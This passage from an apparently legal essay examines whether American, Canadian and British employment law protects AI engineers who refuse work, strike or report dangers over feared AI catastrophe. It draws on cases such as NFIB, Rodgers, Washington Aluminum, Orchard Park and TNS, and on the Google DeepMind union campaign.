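Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan argued in dissent that the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers workplace hazards whether or not people also face them elsewhere. OSHA has long had rules on fire, faulty wiring, noise and unsafe drinking water, all of which also exist outside work. The dissenters also relied on OSHA's finding that employees often cannot control how close they come to other people at work. Underhill interpreted the British statute in much the same way.

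After *NFIB*, an American employee may still be able to refuse work over a danger that also exists outside work. The majority relied heavily on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before an agency can exercise powers of vast economic and political significance, and a single employee who walks out exercises no such power. A court could accept that OSHA may not make 84 million people choose between vaccination and testing, and still hold that a nurse without a mask reasonably feared for her life.

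Still, an employer's lawyer would cite the ruling in a refusal case, because the federal regulation on refusals is based on the same Act and also requires a hazardous condition at the workplace. The ruling would also be a serious obstacle to a new OSHA rule letting employees refuse work over a risk to humanity in general, because the agency would have to explain why that was a rule about occupational safety.

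### Covid refusals in Canada and the United States

Nicolas Juzda, an employee of Elections Canada, made a much better attempt than Rodgers to connect the danger with his workplace. He had worked in the office for almost two years while it was nearly empty. In March 2023, when the agency was about to bring its other staff back and had just made masks optional, he refused to keep working there. He sent a detailed report on how Covid spreads, in which he put the chance of long Covid after an infection at 30% to 40%. He said he would gladly return under safer conditions.

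Juzda lost at every stage. His employer and a workplace committee found no danger, and the government's Labour Program called his refusal frivolous and his fears "speculative and hypothetical". The Federal Court upheld the Labour Program's decision in *Juzda v. Attorney General of Canada* (2025). The judge noted that Juzda treated the "mere possibility" of catching Covid at the office as a danger, while the officials had also considered his vaccinations, his lack of known medical conditions and the employer's precautions. The judge reviewed only whether the officials' decision was reasonable and did not decide for himself how dangerous the office was. But the case shows that an employee can identify exactly how work exposes him to harm and still lose because the remaining risk seems too small.

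A Quebec decision from 2020 had a similar result. According to Stikeman's *Right of Refusal Under Quebec's Act Respecting Occupational Health and Safety* (2021), a refusal over Covid will normally fail if the employer has taken appropriate measures, such as supplying protective equipment. The worker in the 2020 case also failed to prove that he had told his employer he was refusing.

Refusals over infection do sometimes succeed. OHS Insider's *Is Fear of Catching an Infectious Illness Valid Grounds* covers nine Canadian cases about illnesses from SARS to Ebola, and workers won two of them. In one of the two, from 2014, Quebec paramedics said their ambulance company had not trained or equipped them to deal with Ebola. An inspector agreed and ordered the company to provide training, protective clothing and a plan for disinfection. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but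 the paramedics' case differs from Juzda because their job could bring them into contact with Ebola patients, whom most Canadians would never meet, and because their employer had left out precautions it could easily have taken.

In the United States, some employees bypassed the refusal rules and argued that their dismissals violated public policy. One had missed work while waiting for a Covid test result, and had complained to Pennsylvania's health department that his company was not following the governor's Covid orders. When he tried to return with a negative result, the company dismissed him. According to National Law Review's *Governor's COVID-19 Orders Are Not Public Policy, Pennsylvania Federal Court Says*, a federal judge threw out both his claims, one based on the complaint and the other on the absence.

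Another federal judge in Pennsylvania allowed a similar claim to proceed, although that employee had complained rather than refused work. According to The Employer Handbook's *Can you fire an employee for complaining*, the judge relied on the pandemic "combined with potential violations of medical ethical rules and practice protocols". The professional rules seem to have made the difference. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2023) reasoned similarly in another Covid dismissal. It required the employee to show a clear public policy in a constitution, statute, regulation or the common law, and a widespread danger, however deadly, is not such a policy.

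### LeRoy's comparison of old and new refusals

The pandemic also changed who refused work. *Refusing Work To Avoid Serious Injury or Death* (LeRoy, 2021) covers 109 American rulings from 1944 to 2020 on employees who were disciplined or quit after refusing work they thought could injure or kill them, and compares these rulings with twelve Covid cases from 2020 and 2021. The older disputes came mostly from mining, construction and transport, while the Covid disputes came from schools, law, healthcare, social services, food preparation and building cleaning.

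Employees lost most of the older cases, which LeRoy attributes to the narrowness of the statutes. The Emergency Paid Sick Leave Act gave workers broader protection during the pandemic until it expired at the end of 2020. Twelve cases are too few to show whether employees did better or worse during Covid, and such rulings leave out everyone who settled or never complained. The comparison is better evidence of the kinds of work legislators designed the rules for.

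In an interview for the University of Illinois, LeRoy said that work-refusal laws work well when a court can readily understand the physical hazard, such as a falling mine roof, splashing molten lead or an underwater leak from an oil rig (Ciciora, 2021, *Work-refusal safety laws serve employees poorly during pandemic*). He thinks they work badly for chemicals, radiation and viruses, and proposes that OSHA's refusal rule also cover invisible exposures.

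That reform would have helped many people during Covid, but it would do little for the engineer in Case A. Laboratories can detect a virus and epidemiologists can count the deaths it causes, whereas her 2% estimate rests on an argument about a system that nobody has built yet. She also isn't claiming that anything at the office is entering her body, and the hazards LeRoy wants to protect employees from, though hard to see, still reach them at work.

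### California's emergency law

California's legislators considered a much wider right during the pandemic and then narrowed it. An early version of State Senator María Elena Durazo's SB 1044 would have protected any employee who stayed away from a workplace in an area under a state of emergency "because the employee feels unsafe". Read literally, this would have protected an employee with no reasonable basis for her fear. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2022) noted that the bill would create another exception to at-will employment and that the California Chamber of Commerce had labelled it a "job-killer".

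The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1044* (2022), became section 1139 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from punishing someone for leaving or staying away from work because she reasonably believes that the workplace is unsafe due to an emergency condition. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, describes two kinds of emergency condition. The first is a disaster or extreme peril at the workplace caused by natural forces or a criminal act. The second is an order to evacuate the workplace, the employee's home or her child's school because of a natural disaster or a criminal act.

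The law expressly excludes a health pandemic. Daily Journal's *New law on emergency conditions at place of employment* describes the exclusion as interesting because the bill arose during one. The exclusion is a blunt answer to the floodgates objection. Legislators denied this particular protection to both the cashier in the packed shop and the laser-cutter operator in the half-empty hall, rather than asking courts to distinguish between them.

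The rest of the definition also weakens the engineer's case. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, her belief counts only if a reasonable person would think that entering or staying in the building carried a real risk of being killed or badly hurt. This is close to Underhill's requirement that being at work expose the employee to the danger. The protection also ends once the emergency no longer poses an imminent and ongoing risk, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. The legislators had in mind wildfires and mass shootings, which usually end within days.

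Case A plainly falls outside section 1139, because there is no disaster at the office and training a model is neither a force of nature nor, in general, a crime. In Case B, a terrorist who used the model to start an epidemic would be committing a criminal act, but the result might well count as a health pandemic, and the employees would then lose the protection just as the epidemic began. Either way, section 1139 would not protect the engineer a week before release, when refusing might still do some good.

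### Wider rights in climate emergencies

Climate change is another danger that reaches nearly everyone, and labour advocates have used it to argue for a stronger right to refuse. The best-developed proposal is *The Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* (Christman, 2023), a policy brief for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group. Christman estimates that about 38.7 million Americans work in industries that can routinely expose them to climate dangers such as heat, floods and wildfire smoke. She describes a candle factory in Kentucky whose workers faced threats of dismissal if they left to shelter from an approaching tornado. Eight of them died when the building collapsed.

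In her view, the existing federal right is both too vague and too narrow. An employee has to guess what a reasonable person would think of the danger, which encourages her to doubt what she knows from experience. Even if she refuses to work, OSHA advises her to stay at the worksite until her employer orders her to leave, which is dangerous advice in a flood. She also can't count on an inspector, because OSHA would need 165 years to inspect every workplace under its jurisdiction once, according to a 2020 calculation by Christman's organisation.

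Christman wants workers to be able to judge a dangerous situation for themselves as it develops and, in an evacuation, to refuse work before they leave home. She would support the right with paid leave, tougher penalties for retaliation and better unemployment insurance, because many people cannot afford to lose their wages by using it.

The law should tolerate many false alarms about tornadoes because the possible harms are so unequal. If an employee flees and the tornado misses the factory, her employer loses part of a shift, but if she stays and it hits, she may die. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, even though far more than one life is at stake. A tornado passes within the hour and the employee goes back to work, whereas the engineer in Case A cannot name a day when her alarm will be over.

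Moreover, Christman's proposal concerns people whom climate change endangers at work. She lists oil and gas extraction among the exposed industries, so a worker on a rig could refuse to stay there during a hurricane. The proposal would not let him refuse to drill because burning the oil makes future hurricanes worse. The engineer in Case A likewise objects to her work's effects on the world, and the proposed reform would protect her only from dangers she faces at work.

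### Where the danger comes from and where it reaches the employee

Courts have rarely had to separate the source of a danger from the place where an employee is exposed to it. Whirlpool's wire screen was both, and a worker could avoid the danger by staying off it. During Covid, Leeds Laser Cutting was not the source of the virus, but an employee who went to work there met people who might be carrying it. In Case A, by contrast, the company may be creating the danger, but the engineer is no more exposed to it at work than at home.

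| Danger | Where it comes from | Does going to work add to the employee's exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool's screen | The workplace | Yes |
| Covid in a shop or office | Society at large | Yes, because people mix there |
| A virus that researchers handle | The laboratory | Yes |
| Climate change, for an oil worker who objects to drilling | His industry, among others | Not in the sense he objects to |
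| Case A | Her company, among others | No |

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a bad month of the pandemic an employee had a 1% chance of catching Covid if she stayed at home and a 3% chance if she went to work. Refusing to go in cut her risk by two-thirds. If the engineer in Case A is right, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 2% whether she goes to work or stays at home.

A Canadian case from before the pandemic confirms that the source of a danger can be far away, as long as the danger reaches the workplace. In March 2011, shortly after the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant, an Ontario border officer named Damian Azeez refused to sort mail from Japan, fearing it was radioactive. In *Damian Azeez and Canada Border Services Agency* (2013), the appeals officer at the Occupational Health and Safety Tribunal Canada considered only whether the mail could carry enough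 radiation to harm the people who handled it, not how far away the reactors were. Azeez lost after a government expert testified that even someone living in Tokyo would receive about 140 microsieverts in a year, roughly a seventh of the Canadian limit for the public, and that contamination on the mail would be much lower.

The principles in that decision could help the engineer somewhat, but they came from earlier court rulings on a definition of danger that Parliament has since replaced. An employee did not have to establish exactly when the harm would occur. Expert opinion or an inference from known facts could support a reasonable expectation of injury. But the circumstances that would cause the injury had to be a reasonable possibility, not a mere one, and "hypothesis or conjecture" was not enough. For radiation, there were instruments, dose limits and an agency that both sides could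 consult. In Case A there is no agreed way to measure the risk, so the engineer's estimate is hard to refute but also hard to distinguish from conjecture.

Her best argument that *Rodgers* could cover her starts from Underhill's statement that the danger "must arise at the workplace". The danger she fears arises there far more directly than Covid did in a metalworking shop. Underhill also discussed an earlier case, *Harvest Press v McCaffrey*, in which the danger came from a colleague's abusive behaviour. The appeal tribunal held in that case that the law isn't limited to the physical state of the premises. So it should not matter that the hazard in Case A is what her colleagues are building.

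She could add that the reasons for rejecting Rodgers's claim do not apply to hers. The employment judge said that his decision to stay away until the national lockdown ended could not "lie at the door" of his employer, which had no control over the pandemic. An AI company, however, controls which models it trains. The floodgates objection is also weaker in one respect. Almost every employee in Britain could have refused work over Covid, but only people who help build dangerous AI systems could claim that their own workplace was the source of this danger.

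The company has a better argument. In the same sentence, Underhill explained that for a danger to arise at the workplace, the employee must believe she is subject to it because she is there. He also said the section's purpose was to protect employees who absent themselves "in order to avoid that danger", but the engineer cannot avoid an AI catastrophe by absenting herself.

She might reply that her absence does make her slightly safer, because the project loses a worker. If she expects the model to kill everybody with a probability of 2%, and her own work accounts for a thousandth of that risk, her refusal would reduce her own chance of dying by one in 50,000. But this assumes that nobody takes over her tasks. She would also be using section 100(1)(d), which gives employees a right to get away from a danger, to make the danger smaller for everyone. A tribunal would probably tell her to rely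 on section 100(1)(e) instead, where she would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

In *NFIB*, the Supreme Court of the United States repeatedly stressed that the Act protects employees from the hazards of their work. Its example of the virus researcher fits that purpose, because she works beside the virus and could be the first person it infects. An AI engineer could use the example only if she had some reason to think that a dangerous model would harm the company's staff before, or more than, everyone else. The engineer in Case A cannot give such a reason, because she cannot say how the harm would happen at all. She might also argue that OSHA's rule failed because Covid was causally "untethered" from the workplace, whereas a catastrophe that begins in a company's data centre is tethered to it. That is a fair reading of the word "causal", but it does not account for the Court's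 emphasis on the hazards of work.

All of these rulings depend on where the employee is exposed. A legislature could instead protect refusals based on the hazards the work creates, and British Columbia has done roughly that. Workers there must not perform work if they have reasonable cause to believe that it creates an undue hazard to the health and safety of any person (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2020). The rule is a duty as well as a protection, and "any person" includes people unconnected to the company, so an engineer at an AI company in Vancouver could try to use it.

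A rule of this kind raises the floodgates objection in another form, because it could let employees refuse most of what certain companies do, even though it would not let the whole workforce stay at home during a pandemic. Oil workers could cite climate change, and people who make weapons or cigarettes would have an even simpler case. British Columbia limits the problem by requiring that the hazard be "undue" and that the refusal have an objective basis. Courts would still have to decide which lawful industries are unduly hazardous, a question judges normally prefer to leave to legislators.

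In Case B, the engineer in Vancouver would have a respectable argument. She has test results, and the task she refuses is the one that would give strangers access to the model. She would not have to show that she is in more danger at the office than at home. In Case A, the wording would remove the obstacle that defeats her under *Rodgers*, but she would still face the one that defeated Juzda and Azeez. Officials called Juzda's fears speculative even though he could cite a disease that was already killing people in his city.

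## Refusing together: strikes and joint protest

An American employee who refuses a task on her own usually has to show that it puts her in immediate danger, but she may not have to show any danger if she refuses together with colleagues. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects strikes and other joint protests by employees of private companies, with or without a union. But the employees must be acting in their interests as employees, and engineers who refuse work to protect strangers from a catastrophe usually aren't acting in those interests.

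### Section 7 and the cold machine shop

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" to bargain collectively or for "other mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, can order a company to reinstate employees it fired for using this right and to pay their lost wages.

The leading case on spontaneous walkouts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). On January 5, 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit (about −12°C), and the furnace that heated the company's machine shop had broken down overnight. The foreman saw the machinists huddling together and remarked that "if those fellows had any guts at all, they would go home". Seven of the eight left. They had no union, and a company rule forbade them to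 leave without the foreman's permission. The company's president fired them that morning.

A federal appeals court ruled that the men had lost their protection by leaving without making a demand the company could grant. The Supreme Court disagreed, because several of the men had complained about the cold before and, with nobody representing them, they had to speak for themselves as best they could. The company also pointed out that it was already repairing the furnace. The Court replied that the repairs might have made the walkout unnecessary and unwise, but that whether a labor dispute exists does not depend on whether the decision to protest was reasonable.

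This is a large advantage for someone who fears a diffuse risk. Engineers who walked out over a qualifying grievance would not have to show that the danger was imminent, that anyone was breaking the law or that a 2% chance of catastrophe was a sound estimate. Canadian officials could reject Nicolas Juzda's refusal because they found his fears speculative, but the Board could not reject a section 7 claim for that reason.

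The activity has to be concerted, which normally means that employees act together or that one of them tries to bring about group action. Merely talking with a colleague is not enough. In a legal memo on a dispute from March 2020, NLRB lawyers considered a nurse who had refused to work with shared isolation gowns. She had discussed the gowns with a colleague before writing to the employer, but the lawyers found no evidence that the two were preparing group action. An engineer who complains to colleagues and then refuses alone would probably lose on the same ground. She would have a much better claim if she had asked them to refuse with her.

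Some joint action is unprotected whatever its purpose. The Court in *Washington Aluminum* included in this category action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, and disloyalty so serious that it is "indefensible". The disloyalty exception comes from a 1953 case about television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their own dispute with it. An engineer who tells the public that her company's model could kill millions makes a far more serious attack on its product. She would be legally safer if she and her colleagues openly tied the warning to a demand about their work.

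### Protests on behalf of other people

"Mutual aid or protection" covers more than an employee's own pay and conditions. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a paper company in Texas stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter at its plant. One item urged them to write to legislators to oppose putting the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, into the state constitution. Another criticised the President for vetoing an increase in the minimum wage, although the company already paid its workers more than the proposed minimum.

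The company argued that section 7 covers only employees' disputes with their own employer about matters the employer can affect. The Court rejected this, holding that employees may also support employees of other companies and try to improve their lot through legislators, agencies and courts.

But the justices assumed that at some point the connection with employees' interests becomes "so attenuated" that section 7 no longer applies, and they left the Board to find that point. They also suggested in a footnote that the permissible form of a protest may depend on its object. They quoted a law professor who found it fairly convincing that economic pressure should be unprotected when the employer has no interest in the matter or control over it. Under that approach, engineers who struck against their own company to make Congress slow the whole industry would be in a weaker position than if they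 had handed out leaflets. A strike to stop the company's own training run avoids this objection because the company can stop the run, but the engineers would still have to connect the run with their interests as employees.

The NLRB dealt with that connection in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004). In early July 2002, a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, became dangerously hot. By July 4 it had sent four residents to hospital, and others were lethargic and taking off their clothes. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the state's patient care hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant. Pretending to be a resident's relative, Reed said that residents were dehydrated, that the staff had no water and that she was very hot, and asked for someone to come and look. The home suspended both women and later dismissed Reed.

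The Board held, three to two, that the call was concerted but not protected. The majority commended the women but said they had acted for the residents, not for themselves, as both had testified. In the majority's view, the Act protects "employees' interests as employees", and anyone punished for protecting patients should look to state whistleblower law or the public-policy exception.

Member Ronald Meisburg, who joined the majority, also wrote a concurring opinion that is even less favorable to AI engineers. He described the residents' well-being as, in effect, the nursing home's product. Factory workers may care a great deal about the goods they make, he wrote, but the nature of those goods is not a condition of employment. In Case B, where tests show that a finished model can help with a biological weapon, the model is much more literally the company's product.

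The two dissenters thought it illogical to separate patient care from the working conditions of the people who provide it. They also distinguished the motive of a protest from its purpose. Reed and Gunnersen may have acted out of concern for the residents, but the purpose of the call was to do something about the heat, which the staff were working in too. In a footnote, the dissenters cited the labour scholar Cynthia Estlund, who argues that employees who jointly express concern about how their work affects the world are already acting for mutual aid or protection. The dissenters did not need to go that far, but if a future Board adopted Estlund's reading, section 7 would cover a joint protest even in Case A.

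The two women lost partly because they testified candidly that they had acted for other people, which is an awkward consequence of the majority's rule. Reed felt faint that afternoon, and a supervisor had refused to let her go home. If the women had called the hotline about their own thirst and exhaustion in the heat, the Board might well have protected the call.

Earlier decisions discussed in *Orchard Park* give a better idea of where the Board draws the line:

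| Case | What the employees did | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Misericordia Hospital (1979) | A head nurse helped prepare a report to an accreditation body that raised concerns about staffing | Yes |
| Lutheran Social Service (1980) | Staff at a home for troubled youths complained about the managers' competence and the quality of care | No |
| Parr Lance Ambulance (1982) | A driver and a medical technician refused to operate a poorly equipped ambulance | Yes |
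| Autumn Manor (1983) | Nursing home staff testified to a state agency about alleged abuse of patients | No |

The ambulance case is the most useful to the engineer, because the two employees refused to work and the missing equipment mainly endangered patients. They won because the missing equipment also affected how they did their jobs, and because if a patient had received inadequate care, the technician could have lost his certification and both employees could have been sued.

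AI engineers have no professional licence to lose. But suppose a company gives its safety team four days for tests that need four weeks, and requires each member to sign the results. The team could protest together about the deadline, the staffing and their personal responsibility for what they sign. Those are working conditions, even if the team's main worry is that the AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

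The engineer in Case A, who objects to training a stronger model at all, has no such grievance. She could say that a catastrophe would kill her and her colleagues too, but being an employee doesn't make her interest in avoiding one any different from that of the rest of the public.

She and her colleagues might do better to demand a new term of employment, such as a contractual right to decline certain projects. The tasks employees must perform are central to their working conditions, and the company could grant the demand without changing its product. A sceptical Board could still say that the protest is really about the product. No reported decision seems to have settled this question for AI, but such a demand is probably the best way for employees whose real worry is a catastrophe to gain section 7 protection.

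### Amazon and Google

Technology workers have tested these limits without obtaining a clear ruling. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon employees, had publicly pressed the company to reduce its effect on the climate. In spring 2020 they also took up the treatment of its warehouse workers during the pandemic, and Amazon fired them in April. A year later, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NLRB reportedly finds against Amazon in firings*, the NLRB told them it would accuse Amazon of unfair labor practices unless the company settled. Amazon said it supported employees' right to criticize their working conditions, but denied that this gave them blanket immunity.

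Amazon settled with the fired tech workers who had criticized it in September 2021 (Axios, *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company*, 2021). According to NECN, an administrative law judge announced the settlement at a virtual hearing, and the parties did not immediately disclose its terms.

Neither the judge nor the Board ever ruled on the dismissals, although many news reports said the Board had found them illegal. The agency's lawyers had decided that the case was strong enough to prosecute, but it settled before a ruling. The case also does not establish that a climate protest is protected. Day (2021), in *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*, links the dismissals to the concerns Cunningham and Costa had raised about warehouse workers. Helping other employees with their working conditions is ordinary mutual aid under *Eastex*. Amazon would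 have had a much stronger defence if the two had spoken only about carbon emissions.

The dispute at Google lacks this helpful mixture of causes. In 2024 the company fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government and military with cloud services and AI, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The dismissed workers took their case to the NLRB, arguing that their protest concerned their working conditions. The Board does not appear to have published a ruling.

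The Google workers face two difficulties. Their main complaint was about what a customer might do with Google's product, which on Meisburg's view is not a condition of employment. Some of them had also occupied company offices, and since a 1930s case about a sit-down strike, the Supreme Court has denied protection to employees who seize their employer's premises. A future ruling against the workers might therefore be based on the occupation and leave open whether a peaceful walkout over Google's contract with the customer would have been protected.

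### Supervisors, partial refusals and replacements

Even when a protest has a qualifying purpose, the Act protects only some of the people who might join it. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning employees who use independent judgement to assign work, direct or discipline others, or hire and fire on the company's behalf. It also excludes managers who help to set company policy. Job titles do not decide who is excluded, but a research lead who assigns experiments to six engineers may have no protection under section 7. In an AI company, such people often know the most about the danger.

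Employees generally may not strike against only part of their job, which is a more serious problem for this kind of objector. They can stop work altogether and give up their pay, but if they stay at work and refuse some tasks, the company may usually dismiss them. Suppose the engineer in Case A and ten colleagues refuse to train the new model but keep maintaining the old one. Their refusal would probably be unprotected even if they had a good grievance about working conditions. They would be safer if they all stopped work entirely. The ambulance crew's victory suggests that the rule is not absolute, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely on that.

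In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court allowed companies to hire permanent replacements for strikers, unless the company's own unfair labor practice caused or prolonged the strike. Replaced strikers have not been dismissed and are entitled to be considered when a suitable job opens up, but they may wait a long time for one. The risk is smaller for employees who are hard to replace. Sofia Liguori, a physicist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI companies cannot withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. That seems right for a large strike but doubtful for a strike by a group of eleven.

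### Section 502 and abnormally dangerous work

Employees who stop work over a serious enough danger may escape the replacement rule. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 provides that quitting work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" is not a strike. Employees can therefore rely on it even if their union has promised not to strike. The Michigan Law Review note *Labor Law* describes an early case in which metal buffers walked out when a blower failed to cool their room and carry away the dust. The Board protected them despite a no-strike clause.

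The Supreme Court restricted section 502 in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974). Miners had refused to work under foremen who had falsified airflow records. The Court held that a union must present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition, and that an honest fear was not enough. It also described the section as protecting employees from immediate danger, which left open how far the section covered a hazard that takes years to kill someone.

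That question arose at a plant in Jonesboro, Tennessee, where about a hundred unionised employees of the company TNS made armour-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium. Breathing or swallowing the dust over a long period can cause cancer, and it may also poison the kidneys. In March 1981, the union warned that its members would not work after April 30, when their contract expired, unless TNS corrected the safety problems that inspectors had found. They walked out on May 1. In July the company announced that it would hire permanent replacements, and when the workers offered to return the following February, it refused to take them back.

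An administrative law judge ruled for the workers in 1987. The Board reversed her decision in 1992, but the three members who voted against the workers could not agree on a reason. Two thought section 502 covered toxic exposure only if conditions had become significantly worse, or if cumulative exposure had reached a point at which any more would create an unacceptable risk. They decided what was abnormal by looking at conditions at the TNS plant itself, not in the rest of the nuclear industry. The third thought the workers had to lose because they also wanted a better contract, so danger was not the "sole cause" of the walkout. In *Oil Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (1995), the D.C. Circuit rejected the sole-cause test as legally wrong. That left no majority for any reading of the section, and the court sent the case back to the Board.

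In 1999 the Board changed sides and ruled for the workers. It set out a test for slow, cumulative dangers:

1. The employees believed in good faith that their working conditions were abnormally dangerous.
2. That belief contributed to the walkout.
3. Ascertainable, objective evidence supported it.
4. The perceived danger posed an immediate threat to their health or safety.

The Board interpreted the fourth condition loosely, even though the condition seems to rule out any claim about slow harm. It reasoned that with this kind of hazard, there will probably never be one moment when employees obviously have to leave.

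The case ended in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit with *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Boggs, 2002). The court ruled against the workers, though it accepted almost all of the Board's interpretation of the law. It agreed that the danger need not be real if objective evidence supports the employees' belief in it, that section 502 protects employees whether or not they have promised not to strike, and that a company may not permanently replace them.

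The workers lost because the court found the evidence of danger insufficient. The Board had relied on uranium dust above the permitted concentration at 11 workstations, the long use of respirators, radiation doses higher than typical in the nuclear industry, and uranium in the workers' urine. The court regarded the respirators as a response to the danger, not a danger in themselves. The radiation doses had stayed below the legal limit since 1978, and regulators had set that limit with a large margin of safety.

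The urine results are harder to dismiss. Between 1977 and 1981, 52% of the employees had at least one sample above the level at which US Army guidelines called for notice, and 19.5% had one above the level that called for action. The court still described the results as within the Army's standard, which Tennessee had adopted.

The court also gave weight to the fact that state inspectors could have closed the plant but had not. A regulator's inaction does not automatically defeat a claim. It might count for little if the regulator had moved too slowly, had missed or misunderstood egregious evidence, or was not fully informed, but the Board had not shown any of these. The court added that it would be unfair to make TNS pay for the Board's delays, and it ended the case 21 years after the walkout.

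So employees can in principle rely on section 502 against a danger that builds up slowly, but they need measurements, and measurements within official limits will rarely be enough. The parts of the ruling that favour employees are also less secure than they were. The court adopted the Board's reading of section 502 because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* (2024) and left earlier rulings standing, but a different appeals court could now interpret section 502 for itself.

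An engineer might compare successive AI models with the uranium dust, because each adds a little to a risk that could eventually be fatal. No federal agency licenses the training of AI models as nuclear regulators license a uranium plant, so her employer could not infer much from the absence of an order to stop. But she could not show that the company had exceeded official limits either, because there are none. And section 502 covers only dangerous conditions "at the place of employment". The dust accumulated in the workers' bodies because they went to work, whereas the risk in Case A reaches the engineer wherever she is.

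### Trade disputes in Britain and the DeepMind campaign

British law has no general right to strike, but it protects a union from being sued for organising a strike if the strike is part of a "trade dispute" and the union has held a proper ballot. Employees fired for joining a protected strike can claim unfair dismissal, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed a twelve-week limit on that protection. Union members who walk out without their union's backing usually have no such claim, so Britain treats a spontaneous walkout like the one in Baltimore more harshly than the United States does.

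Section 244 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines a trade dispute as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects, including terms and conditions of employment, the physical conditions of work, the allocation of duties, dismissals and discipline. A strike mainly about government policy or the state of the world falls outside this definition, so the employer can ask a court to stop it, even though the Act does not expressly ban political strikes.

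The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn*. In 1977, a broadcasting union threatened to black out the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup Final to South Africa to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had asked the BBC for a contractual term excusing staff from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. Lord Cross later objected in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn a dispute with no real connection to employment into a trade dispute just by demanding a contractual term. Parliament also narrowed the definition in 1982 by adding the words "wholly or mainly". Denning's suggestion therefore helps AI engineers, but they cannot safely rely on it.

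A later case strengthens their position. In 2003, the House of Lords held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive boy were in a trade dispute, because they disagreed with their school about what work it could require. Engineers who refuse to train a particular model could describe their dispute in the same way. An employer would answer that the teachers had to face the boy in class every day, whereas the engineers object to what happens after their work leaves the workplace.

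Employees at Google DeepMind in London, who want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, may eventually test this. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that their campaign began after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", a deal that more than 600 Google employees opposed in an open letter. When the DeepMind employees sought union recognition in May 2026, the company declined to grant it voluntarily for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday" but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

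The talks did not satisfy the staff, and on November 12 two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports this, citing WIRED. A union official complained that Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout. Google has been more accommodating about access to its buildings. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will let another union, Prospect, recruit there under a new law that gives unions a right of entry.

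Even if the unions win the ballot, the law will not force Google to negotiate about military work. Compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is already relying on such a limit. But a trade dispute can cover more subjects than those an employer must bargain over. If Google refused to discuss a right to decline projects, the unions could still ballot their members and argue that the strike was over terms of employment.

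They would also have more choice about how to strike. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes". Computer Weekly describes these as employees abstaining from work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. In the United States, that would probably count as an unprotected partial strike. In Britain, a union can ballot for "action short of a strike", and members who take part have the same protection against dismissal as full strikers, though the company may withhold pay for work they do not do in full.

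One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about existential risk than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. The same employee said some people at Anthropic are already interested in organising. American engineers who organise could bargain for a right to refuse, but a strike over the models themselves would be hard to reconcile with *Orchard Park*.

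## Reporting a danger to the public under general whistleblower law

In *Orchard Park*, the NLRB advised employees punished for protecting other people to look to whistleblower law, among other remedies. How much this law helps an AI engineer depends on where she works. California's general statute protects private employees who report illegal conduct. New York, Britain and France also protect some reports of danger even when nobody is breaking the law. An engineer who can document how a particular model could hurt people has a good chance of protection under these broader laws. An engineer with only a general fear of catastrophe usually has little protection, even if she thinks many people could die. The protection described here is for reporting a danger, and whether she has a right to refuse the work is a separate question.

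### California and reports of illegality

Section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. She is also protected if finding such problems is her job, which matters for members of a safety team. The section does not cover disclosures to the press.

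An employee who reports a breach of a minor regulation has a claim, but one who reports a lawful project does not, even if the project could kill a million people. Training a stronger model is probably legal, so Section 1102.5(b) does not protect the engineer in Case A.

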